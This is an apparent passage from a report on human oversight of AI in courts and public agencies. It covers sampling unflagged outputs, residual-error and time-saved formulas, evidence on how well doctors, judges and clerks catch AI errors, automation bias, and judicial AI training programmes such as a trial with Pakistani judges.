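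A clean record also applies only to the version of the tool that was reviewed. The EDPS recommends reassessing human oversight whenever the system changes. Runyon reports that Siva Appavoo, who manages AI for the New Jersey courts, told a webinar that the complexity comes after launch, when a court has to keep checking that the model, the data and the context have not changed. The safest response to a major update is a short return to full review.

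Spot checks alone can be slow to reveal a new fault. Suppose a supervisor reads a random 10% of the documents, a rate the EDPS gives as an example for auditing decision logs. If an update causes errors in one document in five, the office will issue about 50 documents on average, about ten of them wrong, before a faulty one turns up in the sample.

### Checking what the AI did not flag

When a tool sorts documents instead of writing them, its mistakes on the unflagged items go unseen unless somebody samples those too.

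In a made-up example, a court receives 10,000 briefs, 2,000 of which have a formatting defect. The AI flags 1,900 of the defective briefs and 400 that have no defect.

| | AI flags it | AI does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Sound | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,300 | 7,700 | 10,000 |

Staff who carefully review only the 2,300 flagged briefs will remove the 400 false flags but won't find the 100 defects the AI missed. At five minutes a brief, their review will take about 192 hours, compared with 833 hours to read every brief. However, "no flag" is also an AI output, and nobody reviews it for the other 7,700 briefs.

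Staff can estimate how many defective briefs the tool missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged ones. In a sample of 300, which would take 25 hours to check, they should find about four. Four in 300 implies about 103 in the whole unflagged pile, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 260. There is only about a 2% chance that the sample would contain no defective briefs. After the check, about 96 would still be in the pile. If that is too many, the court can adjust the tool to flag more briefs, or add an ordinary software rule for whichever defect the AI keeps missing.

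American litigants already use random sampling when they search millions of documents for evidence to hand over. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved a random sample of the documents that keyword searches had not picked up. The drug company objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it. The plaintiffs had proposed 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents, however large the collection is.

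In a later dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 set-aside documents and found two that it should have handed over, according to the ruling on FindLaw. At that rate, the set-aside documents would include about 490 more, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 1,800.

Sampling only the unflagged items misses the reviewers' own errors. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of evidence specialists, warns that this can make a search look more complete than it was, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have reviewed. In the example, if staff wrongly dismissed 5% of the 1,900 correct flags, they would let 95 defective briefs through, almost as many as the AI missed. A second person could detect this by rereading some of the briefs whose flags staff dismissed.

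Agencies can apply the same approach to benefit claims. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated it for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In some states, experienced staff recheck SNAP cases before payment. The simulation used real records of past payment errors but assumed the AI tool's performance. The hypothetical tool flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, and 80% of its flags are right. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors.

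Under these assumptions, review corrects 64% of the visible errors (80% of 80%) but none of the errors that leave no trace in the file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood therefore also simulated reviewers who finish checking the AI flags and then search unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model rates most likely to contain an error. Relying on those risk ratings alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

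An office that reviews the riskiest unflagged cases will find more errors per hour than one that picks them at random. But it can't use the result to estimate how many errors remain overall, because it looked where errors were most likely. To make that estimate, it also needs to review a small random sample.

### How many errors remain after review

A simple formula estimates how many errors get through when a person reviews every output:

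remaining error rate = AI error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss.

Suppose 20% of AI-drafted minutes contain a wrong decision, and reviewers miss 30% of those errors. After review, 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, of the minutes would still contain a wrong decision. If reviewers missed 70%, roughly the share the physicians missed, the figure would be 14%. This calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error they find and add none of their own.

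Minutes can contain more errors after an AI tool improves if reviewers become less careful. If an upgrade halves the tool's error rate from 20% to 10%, but reviewers start to miss 70% of errors instead of 30%, the error rate after review rises from 6% to 7%. An office that measures only the tool's error rate would report a large improvement even though the final minutes had got worse.

The share of errors missed also depends on how long reviewers look. Lijo uses a model in which each further minute of checking finds a fixed proportion of the remaining errors. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a five-minute review misses 37% of errors, a ten-minute review 14% and a fifteen-minute review 5%. Real reviewers get tired and may look in the same wrong place twice, so the last few errors are probably harder to find than in the model. Better links help reviewers find each error faster,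 so they can catch more in the same time.

### When checking uses up the time saved

The time formula compares the reviewed AI draft with the old method:

time saved = manual time − (review time + error rate × correction time).

In another illustrative example, a secretary needs 90 minutes to write up a two-hour meeting without AI. One AI draft in five contains an error that takes 15 minutes to correct, so corrections add an average of 3 minutes per draft. The time saved depends almost entirely on how the secretary reviews the draft.

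| Method of review | Review time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the links for votes, names and action items, then check the agenda | 30 minutes | 90 − (30 + 3) = 57 minutes |
| Play the whole recording at one and a half times normal speed | 80 minutes | 90 − (80 + 3) = 7 minutes |
| Play the whole recording at normal speed | 120 minutes | 90 − (120 + 3) = −33 minutes |

An 87-minute review cancels out all the time the AI saves. If a policy required a full replay at normal speed, using the AI would take longer than the secretary's old method, and staff would have a strong incentive to ignore the policy.

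Research on longer tasks shows the same effect. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, used 220 tasks that took experts an average of 404 minutes by hand. Reviewing an AI version took 109 minutes. The researchers assumed that the expert would redo the whole task unless the AI version was better than a human one. GPT-4o's version was better 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would take longer than not using AI. GPT-5's version was better 39% of the time, which would make the experts 1.12 times as fast and save about 44 minutes per task.

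Both models are old, and newer ones need fewer corrections. But as Lijo points out, if reviewing every output still takes 109 minutes, even a perfect, instant model could make this work only about 3.7 times as fast. Lijo also notes that a draft can be judged worse than an expert's version and still need only small repairs, so GPT-5 could have made the work anywhere from 1.1 to 3.6 times as fast.

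The formula leaves out several costs. Aaron Judy told the webinar that courts sometimes budget for the purchase but forget updates, retraining and legal compliance. The total should also include time for spot checks, planted errors and the log. People often review human work too, but Patwardhan and colleagues did not count that time. If the chair already reads every set of handwritten minutes, an office should add that time to the manual figure.

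The formula's largest omission is the time lost to errors that get through, so a secretary who approves every draft unread appears to save the most time. Lijo corrects for this by dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task. The result is the most time a missed error can take up before the tool stops being worthwhile. For example, if checking meeting minutes through links saves 57 minutes per set but leaves five more errors per hundred sets than writing them by hand, the limit is 57 ÷ 0.05, or 1,140 minutes (19 hours) per error. A committee can usually correct an error in a few minutes at its next meeting, so the quicker review is worthwhile.

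The same saving would not be worth the risk for minutes of a staff disciplinary panel, where one wrong sentence could lead to an appeal that takes weeks. If reviewing those minutes carefully takes longer than writing them, the office can use the tool for a smaller task, such as listing decisions with their times in the recording, or keep writing the minutes by hand.

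## How well do people catch AI errors?

People miss many AI errors, and the share they catch varies widely between tasks. In a 2025 experiment, most doctors failed to fix errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted replies to patients. But people who reviewed notes produced by speech-recognition software removed most of the serious errors.

The research covers two tasks. In one, an official decides whether to follow an AI prediction, such as the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. In the other, someone checks text that AI has written. A secretary can compare minutes with a recording, but an official cannot check a prediction against an event that has not happened yet. Experiments on predictions are therefore only indirect evidence of how well people check text.

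### The case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that they share an unexamined assumption that officials can notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it. Green argues that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot.

On this view, a policy that relies on weak reviewers can do harm because it makes a faulty tool look safe. Suppose a benefits agency buys software that wrongly marks one claimant in ten as a fraud risk. When critics object, the agency replies that a caseworker reviews every case. If the caseworker upholds nearly all the flags, that reply reassures the public without protecting the claimants. The agency and the vendor can then blame the caseworker, who made the final decision but did not choose the tool.

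Green would move the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

One reply to this argument draws on evidence that Green also cites, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who screen reports of child abuse see a risk score for each family. A software fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had other information about the family, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

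Another reply is that a reviewer who misses most errors still stops some. If the agency removed the caseworker and changed nothing else, every wrong flag would take effect. This does not answer the complaint about blame, but it means weak review is a reason to improve both the tool and the review, not necessarily to abandon the review.

Green's argument is about algorithms that governments use in making decisions, so it also applies less directly to simple office work. A court that wants AI help with committee minutes has a recording to check against and members who will complain about mistakes. Requiring public approval for each such tool would be excessive. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable on a smaller scale, because a court can test how many errors its secretary catches before relying on that review.

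### Officials and judges who receive predictions

Experiments in the Netherlands tested two ways an algorithm's advice might mislead officials. They might defer to the algorithm whatever it recommends, or accept its advice selectively, when it fits a stereotype.

In the first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

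The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither pattern. This may be partly due to the recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm had discriminatory results. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

These results are only partly reassuring. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so people who wrongly deferred to both would show no automation bias. Participants also judged a case on paper, whereas an office worker sees months of mostly correct outputs before a wrong one.

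The best field evidence on judges comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, gives the trial's original design and describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the researchers randomly chose half of the first hearings after an arrest and showed the judicial officer risk scores and a recommendation, either to set cash bail or to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment. In the other half, the officer saw neither the scores nor the recommendation.

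Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The table compares the two groups using the paper's counts.

| Officer's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

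Seeing the recommendations changed decisions modestly, but the officers still rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations.

It is harder to measure whether officers rejected the right recommendations. When an officer sets bail, nobody can observe whether the person would have offended if released on a signature bond. Randomisation partly solves this problem by making the two groups alike, so about the same share of each would offend if everyone received a signature bond. If officers in one group give fewer signature bonds to people who then offend, they must have set bail for correspondingly more of the people who would have offended. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

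Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing officers the tool's recommendation made no significant difference to the accuracy of their decisions. They also found no sign in the overrides that officers were good at identifying the tool's mistakes. But following the tool automatically would have been worse, because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

The researchers also used Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to decide the same cases from 12 facts about each person. It too set unnecessary bail more often than the officers did. Llama 3 was released in 2024 and is far behind the models of late 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would do. But a better model given only those 12 facts would still lack the information that officers could get from a hearing.

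The final results confirmed that the recommendations had little practical effect. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported that 28% of people in the group with recommendations were involved in new criminal activity, against 27% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness either.

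They guess that this was because the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well and because bail rarely deterred anyone. They estimated that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. Even a perfect reviewer could have changed few outcomes, so the trial is weak evidence about reviewers' skill.

Reliance on a score can also change over time. In a large Texas county, a new risk assessment policy increased releases without a financial bond by 6.5% and cut pretrial detention by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. An office that measures how staff use a new tool in the first month may get different results if it measures again in the fourth.

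### People who check text written by AI

The clearest test of people checking AI-drafted text comes from medicine. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

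Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with each error. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, and another four to eight changed something but left the error in place. An edited draft is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the facts. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Other medical studies found higher catch rates for different errors, as the table shows. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects the two results on omissions, and *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports the result on dictated notes.

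| Reviewers | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors | Fix errors in AI-drafted replies | 25–35% dealt properly with each error |
| Clinicians with the source document beside them | Find omissions | Found 50.4% |
| 12 radiologists | Find missing words that the rest of the text reveals | Found 42–92%, with an average of 61.8% |
| Clinicians reviewing speech-recognition notes | Correct clinically significant errors | The error figure fell from 63.6% to 7.8% |

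The last result is the best evidence that human review can work well, since only about an eighth of the original problem remained. One likely reason is that speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, and a clinician who was in the room knows what the speaker said. A secretary checking the minutes of a meeting they attended has the same advantage, but a clerk summarising a file for the first time does not.

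Clinicians with the source in front of them caught only half of the omissions, a rate that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* treats as an optimistic upper bound. The radiologists had an easier task because the surrounding words showed that something was missing. But the doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so omissions are not harder to catch in every setting.

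Records of everyday use show that people often reject AI text altogether. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York who used 19.4% of the drafts an AI tool offered them. The tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to read.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker counted an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that staff used and 0.69 in the 1,438 that they did not. Staff seem to choose better drafts, but the ones they used still contained 36 errors in total, some of which staff may have corrected before sending. A few kinds of omission, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts, but with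 only 132 used drafts, a difference of about one percentage point could easily be chance.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to office work, described in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In July and August 2025, they asked 214 people in the UK and the US to assess drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One task was to tidy up the minutes of a city council meeting, and others involved a library notice, product reviews, an essay and a news summary. Participants saw the AI's plan for the task along with the draft.

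Three of the five plans each contained one planted error, which carried over into the draft. The plan for the council minutes, for example, omitted a necessary step. Participants were less accurate on the three faulty drafts than on the two sound ones, even though the researchers offered a bonus for good feedback.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and current models make fewer mistakes, but that does not make readers better at finding the ones that remain. The planted errors also differed from the ones that worry courts most. Noticing that a plan omits a step takes a different skill from noticing that the minutes record the wrong vote.

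None of these experiments had a clerk compare AI-drafted minutes with a recording, a caseworker check fields extracted from a form, or a judge check a summary against the case file. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a large trial with judges in Pakistan, but it measured resolved cases, appeals and writing quality, which do not show how many AI errors the judges caught. A court that starts by using AI to draft minutes would have to base its expected catch rate on results from medicine or measure its own.

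### Why reviewers miss errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice from a machine, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. A secretary who carefully checks every sentence in the draft can still make an error of omission.

Errors of omission come partly from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. If the draft lists four decisions, the secretary checks those four and may not ask whether there was a fifth. Reading a draft can also prompt people to improve its wording, which may be why some doctors edited their replies without correcting the error.

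Someone who has found nothing wrong in fifty AI-drafted letters has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and will probably read it faster. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people with more confidence in generative AI put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability kept checking. This correlation does not prove that confidence in AI caused the lower effort.

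People also become less attentive when errors are rare. In laboratory experiments on visual search, observers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The exact figures do not carry over to office work, because the observers were looking for objects in pictures rather than errors in text, but a clerk who checks 200 nearly perfect letters could have the same problem.

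Heavy caseloads make AI errors harder to catch. Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" (*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, Ford School, 2025). Under time pressure, the quickest check is whether the text sounds right, and modern AI text nearly always does.

An AI answer can be well written and still get the law wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI models on the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examining committee praised the style and language of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, but the models often cited legal provisions that did not exist or did not apply. The paper warns of a "false sense of legal correctness" among non-experts, though it did not test how readers reacted.

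A model's stated confidence isn't a reliable guide to its errors either. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested AI systems on Indian contract law and found that Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence 31.7% of the time, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1 out of 10, so a clerk who checked only the answers marked as uncertain would have missed many of its errors.

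In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. But a person can believe this and still miss a wrong date in a particular letter.

### How a better tool can make review harder

When developers improve a tool, they may remove the obvious errors before the subtle ones. The reviewer then catches a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if they work as carefully as before.

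In this made-up example, a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors, such as gibberish, and 25% of subtle ones, such as a missing "alleged". These rates stay the same when a new version of the tool makes far fewer obvious errors but just as many subtle ones.

| Per 100 drafts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 16 | 1 |
| Subtle errors | 4 | 4 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 15.4 of 20 (77%) | 1.9 of 5 (38%) |
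| Errors left after review | 4.6 | 3.1 |

The final documents improve, but the reviewer's catch rate falls by half. A manager who sees only the catch rate might wrongly conclude that the reviewer has become careless.

The reviewer's impression of the tool changes even more. At ten drafts an hour, they used to come across an obvious error about every 38 minutes. With the better tool, they come across one every ten hours and overlook most of the subtle ones, so the tool seems almost flawless. If they respond by reading faster and catch only half of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 4.1 errors per 100 drafts will remain, and most of the better tool's benefit will be lost.

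The experiments above did not follow the same reviewers through an upgrade, so it is unclear how much this happens in real offices. The example is still a reason for offices to measure subtle errors separately, and not to assume that a reviewer who did well with last year's tool will do as well with this year's.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Experiments where people choose whether to follow a recommendation give good support for having them decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* and Ghosh and colleagues both cite work in which this step, or similar ones that force people to think, reduced over-reliance. However, people tend to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

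The evidence is weaker for generated text. Ghosh and colleagues had some participants answer questions about the AI's plan before giving their final assessment. One group identified the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed or failed, and a third did both. A control group clicked "Proceed" instead.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than those who considered what might fail, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In an adjusted analysis, people asked about assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those asked no questions, the reverse of the simple averages. Participants found doing both exercises most helpful, but it did not measurably improve their checking. This evidence alone does not justify adding such questions to an office's forms.

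*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph on why the AI recorded a motion as passed gives the secretary more fluent text to trust. The finding indirectly supports providing source links, which make checking easier.

A second AI model can also check the text, but it is much better at finding additions than omissions. *One note in three* (2026) reports tests in which AI models compared medical notes with transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing.

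The models were better at catching omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. They still found only some of the missing content, and an office would have to recalibrate the method on its own documents. For minutes, it would be sensible to have software look for invented statements while the secretary concentrates on missing decisions. A second human reader may also help, but these studies do not measure how much.

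Planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, as they did in Biro's and Ghosh's experiments. It is less certain that planting them regularly also keeps office reviewers alert, but the visual search results suggest it might, because reviewers would see errors more often. An office could also test whether staff are more lenient with AI than with colleagues by copying the design of *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The researchers gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and labelled the score as either a person's or an AI's.

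Whether accountability helps depends on what people are accountable for. In older experiments with simulated flight tasks, participants made fewer automation errors when researchers held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. These results support telling a secretary in advance that someone will compare some of the approved meeting minutes with the recording. They provide weaker support for adding a signature line, which gives the secretary no more time and no better way to check.

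## What should judges and staff learn first, and does training work?

Before using an AI tool, judges and staff should learn which tools and data their office allows and how to check a draft against its source. A large trial in Pakistan suggests that a course on a particular tool makes judges use it much more and changes what they ask it to do. The trial did not measure whether trained judges catch more AI errors, so it does not show that training makes human review more reliable.

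### Skills to test before the first task

A secretary who wants AI help with committee minutes needs six skills. An office can test each one with a short exercise before giving the secretary an account.

| Skill | Exercise |
|---|---|
| Know which tools and data the office allows | Sort ten documents, including a public agenda and a sealed filing, by which tool may receive them, if any |
| Write a usable instruction | Ask the tool for a list of decisions from a recorded meeting, in the office's usual format |
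| Recognise typical errors | Mark the mistakes in a one-page draft that drops an "alleged" and invents an action item |
| Check against the source | Compare a draft with ten minutes of the recording and find the vote it leaves out |
| Record the use | Log the tool, the source used for checking and each correction |
| Know when to stop | Explain what to do if the recording is inaudible or the office's policy does not cover the request |

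Judges and staff should learn the rules on data first because they cannot take back a confidential file after uploading it. Most other beginners' mistakes in this task are easy to correct at the next meeting.

If the instruction is vague, such as "summarise this meeting", the tool decides what to include. It is better to request every decision, with its time in the recording, and to have the tool write "unclear" wherever the recording does not make the outcome clear. Without that option, the model is more likely to make up a plausible answer, as probably happened with Deloitte's references.

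Writing instructions for the AI is easy to teach because learners see the draft improve at once. Checking is harder to teach because learners don't find out what they missed unless the trainer knows where the errors are. A course should include drafts with planted errors, at least one of them an omission. For example, if draft minutes leave out a vote, a learner who checks every sentence and still misses the omission will understand why the draft also needs to be compared with the agenda.

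Part of knowing when to stop is noticing that a task has changed. If the chair wants to use the minutes as evidence in a disciplinary case, for example, the secretary should ask a manager before relying on the AI draft.

### What each role needs in addition

| Role | Additional skills |
|---|---|
| Judge | Decide before reading an AI draft; ask staff how they used AI; recognise AI errors in what the parties file |
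| Clerk | Check names and facts against the docket as well as checking citations; tell the judge which passages came from AI |
| Caseworker | Compare a summary with the claimant's whole file; override the tool; explain the decision in their own words |
| Manager | Choose suitable tasks; allow enough time for review; read the logs; repeat the training when a tool changes |

Judges and managers need training even if they never use the AI tool themselves. A judge who doesn't know that AI summaries can omit witnesses has no particular reason to open the case file. A manager who has never checked a letter carefully may give one clerk 200 to check in a day.

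Caseworkers need more practice spotting omissions than most court clerks do. In court, opposing lawyers may notice that an order overlooks a document, but a benefit claimant often has no lawyer and may never see the summary the caseworker read.

Interns and temporary staff can easily miss an annual course. Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT despite a ban that Neals had given only verbally. An office can require new staff to pass the exercises before they get an account, but this won't stop them from using a personal chatbot. New staff therefore also need to hear the rules and get them in writing on their first day.

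### Programmes for courts

US state courts can use AI Literacy for Courts, a free curriculum from the consortium that devised the four-level risk scale. According to the State Justice Institute's *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly*, it contains more than 20 resources, including videos, webinars, reports and quizzes. Eight are for everyone, and the rest are for particular jobs. The National Center for State Courts offers separate pathways for judges, administrators, staff attorneys, court reporters, clerks and interpreters, according to its *Building AI literacy with role-based learning*.

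The curriculum covers privacy, fairness, human oversight, deepfake evidence and ways to prevent hallucinations, along with practical uses such as translation, legal research and document review. These topics include most of what a beginner needs to know, but a clerk who can define a hallucination in a quiz may still miss one in a draft.

The consortium created a chatbot based on ChatGPT for hands-on practice. NCSC's *AI sandbox* says that judges and staff can try instructions and work with documents while their data stay in the center's protected Microsoft cloud. They see a message when they leave that cloud to try a commercial product. The State Justice Institute's *Supporting Courts AI Readiness and Other Resources* adds that companies will not use the data to train commercial models. Another NCSC statement about its AI work describes the sandbox partly in the past tense, so a court should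 confirm that it is still available before planning a course around it.

A practice chatbot lets people make mistakes without exposing a real case. A trainer could also teach checking by giving everyone the same invented case file and a summary with known errors. Without this exercise, learners may get better at writing instructions for the chatbot but not know how many mistakes they overlooked.

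NCSC's *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) puts a strategy for AI literacy before the choice of a first project, a more practical order than in the center's 2024 guide. Thomson Reuters, whose institute helps to run the consortium, recommends that courts define the skills all staff need and use the curriculum as a supplement when they introduce a particular AI project. Each court still has to teach its own rules, because a national course cannot cover which local files a clerk in Ohio may put into a tool.

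In England and Wales, the Judicial College (2026) trains about 24,000 people, including judges, tribunal members, magistrates, coroners and legal advisers. It runs about 1,700 live courses a year, so it could reach many of these people by adding an AI exercise to courses they already attend. Judges who hear murder, serious sexual offence or public family cases must take further training in those areas every three years, according to its prospectus for 2026 to 2027. A three-year cycle would be too slow for AI, because a tool can change several times between courses.

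The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also refers judges to a Judicial College guide to Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. A short guide is easier to update than a course, but reading it gives judges no practice at finding errors.

Some judicial training is mainly about other people's use of AI. Faulkner (2026), in *UK Judges Being Trained To Spot AI Threats In Courtrooms*, reported that judges in England and Wales were learning to recognise AI use in the courtroom and its threats. In the US, WashU Law's *Legal AI Education and Training for Judicial Personnel* offers live demonstrations of tools that litigants and courts use, and covers lawyers' ethical duties. Finding a false citation in a brief is useful practice for a judge, but the opposing lawyer may find it too. Nobody outside the judge's chambers sees an AI summary of the case file, so the judge and staff have to catch any errors in it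 themselves.

### Use has run ahead of training

Many US federal judges have used AI without attending any training from their courts, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey from December 2025. The survey also found that legal research was the most common use of AI among chambers staff. It went to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied.

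Just over 60% of respondents (69 judges) had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, though only 22.4% did so at least weekly. Asked about training, 45.5% said their court administration had provided none, and 15.7% were not sure. Only 31 judges had attended any. Even if all 31 were among the 69 who had used AI, the other 38 had used it without attending court training.

Lack of interest doesn't seem to be the main reason for low attendance, because about three-quarters of the judges who recalled an offer of training had attended. Attendance was 40% among magistrate judges and 37% among bankruptcy judges, but only 17% among district judges. Both judges who withdrew faulty orders in 2025 sit in district courts.

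Some judges linked training to their policy on AI. One threatened to dismiss anyone caught using it, but was open to allowing it if the team learned to use it judiciously. Another said a colleague's AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified.

The survey received 112 replies, only six of them from appeals judges, and its margin of error is about nine percentage points. Judges who care about AI may have been more likely to reply, and those who use it may have been reluctant to admit it, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

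The share of judges who report using AI also depends on how the question is asked. When Jaitley and colleagues asked what judges used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 who had just reported using one of the tools. Even by this lower estimate, at least 23 judges had used AI without attending court training.

The training question covered only courses from the court administration, so a judge who had taken a university course could correctly answer no. It also covered only the judges' own training, so the survey does not show how many law clerks and interns have had any, although they probably do more of the research with AI.

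### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

In July 2026, Mehmood and colleagues published a trial that covered about half of Pakistan's trial judges, all volunteers. They worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy and divided the judges into three groups.

| Group | Judges | AI tool | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific course | 1,197 | Yes | How to use this tool in judicial work |
| General course | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
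| No tool | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The tool, JudgeGPT, was a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and used retrieval-augmented generation. For each question, it used keyword search to retrieve ten passages from a collection of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, and it linked its answer to those passages in footnotes.

The specific course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. The lecturer showed them helpful and faulty answers, warned them about bias and invented citations, and taught them to check answers against the source. They also took quizzes and completed a final project and five assignments that required AI.

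The general course also had six lectures, five assignments and a project. It covered search tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT. Under the trial plan, *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), judges who had the tool and took the general course were also due to see a warning about hallucinations. The trial therefore compares two kinds of training, rather than training with no training.

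### How the course changed use

The table compares each group that received the tool with the group that did not. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Tool and specific course | Tool and general course |
|---|---|---|
| Logins per judge | +56 (51 to 62) | +10 (6 to 14) |
| Prompts per judge | +212 (185 to 238) | +25 (7 to 44) |
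| Judges who said they often used generative AI | +13 percentage points (3 to 23) | +6 points (−7 to 19) |
| Support for using AI as a judge, on a scale of 1 to 4 | +0.23 (0.09 to 0.36) | +0.23 (0.05 to 0.40) |
| Belief that an AI course can raise productivity, on a scale of 1 to 4 | +0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) | +0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) |

Forty weeks after getting the tool, judges from the specific course had logged in almost 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts on average, while judges from the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts. Mehmood and colleagues describe the difference in use as fourfold. The totals in the table differ by more, about six times for logins and eight times for prompts, but the specific course's totals may be inflated because many of its judges received the tool up to 11 months earlier.

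The specific course required judges to use AI in their assignments, which explains some of this use. But the gap kept growing after the course ended, so the assignments cannot explain all of it.

Access to the tool was enough by itself to change attitudes. Support for using AI rose by the same amount in both groups that had the tool, even though the group that took the general course used it much less. If a court surveys its staff after a course and finds more enthusiasm, the cause may therefore be the appeal of a new tool rather than the course.

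The survey results are also less certain than the login counts because only 1,070 of the 1,559 judges answered. The response rate was about 73% in the specific-course group, 53% in the general-course group and 58% in the group without the tool. To check how much these differences might have affected the results, the researchers removed the highest or lowest answers from the groups with more replies. The estimated effect of the specific course on frequent use stayed positive but ranged from 2 to 32 percentage points.

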